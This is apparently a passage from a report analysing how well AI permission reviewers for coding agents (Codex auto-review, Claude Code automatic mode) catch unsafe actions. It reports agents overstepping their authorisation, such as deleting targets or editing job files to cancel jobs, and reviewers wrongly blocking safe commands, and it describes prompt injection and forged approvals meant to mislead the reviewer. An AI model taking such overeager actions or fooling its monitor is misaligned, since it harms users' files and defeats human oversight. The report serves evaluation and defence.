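The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% matters for a case like `old-data` because the higher figure leaves out some categories, including deletions. If there were five categories of equal size, the reviewer would have denied only about 77% of the cases in the two left out. OpenAI gives no category sizes, so this is only a rough estimate. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that its own researchers often agreed. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

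OpenAI's 99.3% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things, so comparing them can't show that one reviewer misses far fewer attacks. The first figure covers actions that followed an injection, and the second covers agents that went too far while trying to help. OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic collected real ones from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, but it probably contains more cases where the user's wishes were unclear.

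OpenAI's 90.3% for overeager actions is a closer match, since the reviewer missed the other 9.7%. But Anthropic's sample is so small that its 17% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, which includes OpenAI's 9.7%. Even if the cases had been equally difficult, we couldn't tell from these results which reviewer was better. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it used, so nobody else can calculate an interval for its figures.

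The rates for harmless requests have different denominators too. Codex's sandbox lets most actions run without review, and the 99.1% covers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code sends most shell commands to its classifier, including many routine ones that are easy to approve. OpenAI also used requests that users had approved, and since users approve nearly everything, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

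Misses and wrong refusals should be reported together, because reducing one can increase the other. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which is instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of benign ones. The second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged, cut wrong refusals to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic could have advertised a much lower miss rate by leaving out the second stage, but the product would have interrupted people far more often.

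Neither set of figures comes from a test that compares verdicts on the same cases with and without text aimed at the reviewer. OpenAI's prompt injection cases come closest, because its reviewer receives tool outputs and may have read some of the injected text. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of that text addressed the reviewer, or how the verdicts would have differed without it.

### Independent tests of auto mode

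In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first outside test of Claude Code's automatic mode. They gave the agent 128 requests to clean up branches or stored files, cancel jobs or restart services. They varied how vague each request was and placed permitted targets next to similar forbidden ones. The test contained no prompt injection. Automatic mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted (81.0%).

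Claude Code didn't send 51 of those unsafe actions to its classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%).

Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose requests near the limit of what the user had authorised. The 81.0% also depends on their test environment, which used a project file in place of the real list of jobs or stored files. In many real projects, editing such a file would not cancel anything. A language model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Even with these caveats, the 70.3% shows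 that the classifier struggles when the right target depends on details it may not receive.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks and a safe twin of each. Both versions had the same user request and command, but in the dangerous one the program that the command ran also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Claude Code's automatic mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins. It could hardly have done better without information that distinguished the two versions. The test used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model, so the result applies to Claude Code's rules and inputs but not to Anthropic's own classifier.

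The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer refuses the command. With this report, gpt-5.6-luna blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a command in only 1.0% of the safe twins.

In another version, the reviewer received a model's predictions of the command's effects, based on the files the model could read. With predictions, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with the observed effects. But the reviewer with predictions also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so it was refusing many commands because it was unsure about them. A test without the twins would have made the predictions look like the better choice.

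These twins compare harmful and harmless actions, which is one half of a paired test. The other half is missing because Wu and colleagues didn't plant text for the reviewer or let attackers adapt to it. They also ran each task only once. They left Codex out because its default sandbox lets commands change files in the workspace without review, so its reviewer would never have received most of the harmful commands.

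### Anthropic's tests of August 2026

Anthropic published a comparison of automatic mode with human approval when it made automatic mode the default on several plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

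Anthropic also reported that automatic mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that automatic mode allowed. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence that a person who has to approve every action will miss many dangerous ones. The testers were working in an artificial environment, though, and might have taken more care with their own files.

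The number of testers makes the 89% look more certain than it is. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and we learn little more about the classifier by showing one command to a hundred people than by showing it to one. Even if the figure is exact, the classifier would have allowed 116 dangerous commands. Willison pointed out the remaining 11% the next day. He accepted that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

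The classifier missed Apollo Research's attacks at a similar rate. It missed 12% before Anthropic's changes and 7% afterwards, counting both the attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic and a separate set that Apollo withheld. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These two figures are more informative than the totals, which show only the net change.

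Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against complete agents. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode.

No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were $p$, then $n$ independent attempts would all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

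$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate for 720 attempts. But the ten attempts at each scenario share the same task and attack, so they aren't independent. Counting each scenario once gives a bound of about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Neither bound covers types of attack that the testers didn't try.

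The same calculation applies to false alarms. *CodeIPI*, a test of whether coding agents resist injected instructions, reports no false positives in any run, but it has only ten benign samples. With so few samples, the exact upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 26%.

The perfect score is also weak evidence about Anthropic's reviewer, because the main agents resisted nearly every attack themselves and left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. When the testers switched off the permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attackers had also optimised their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks developed against them.

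The Codex results give more information about what a permission system can stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access (about 137) and 5.83% with Auto-review (about 42). Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox that full access removes, so the reduction may not be due entirely to the reviewer.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that an outside researcher later carried out successful attacks on Claude Code, and that Anthropic said the tool was working as designed.

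### Attempts to mislead an approval reviewer

OpenAI's own red-teaming, by human and automated testers, provides the most direct evidence that an attacker can mislead an approval reviewer into approving commands. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI was still working on fixes for the cases the testers found.

OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts these testers made, how many succeeded or where they put the misleading text, so their successes don't give a failure rate. They do show that the 99.3% on synthetic cases doesn't measure resistance to someone trying to deceive the reviewer. Caper could have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might plant text in a file or a program's output so that the report of the program's effects carries it to the reviewer.

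Newer versions can make any of these results obsolete. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, before OpenAI updated its reviewer. By 12 November 2026, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322. By then, interactive sessions on every plan started in automatic mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Outside researchers could run a paired test on Codex's reviewer because OpenAI publishes the reviewer's code. They could give it the same deletion request three times, once with an ordinary README, once with a forged approval and once with no README, then repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes the model or the policy.
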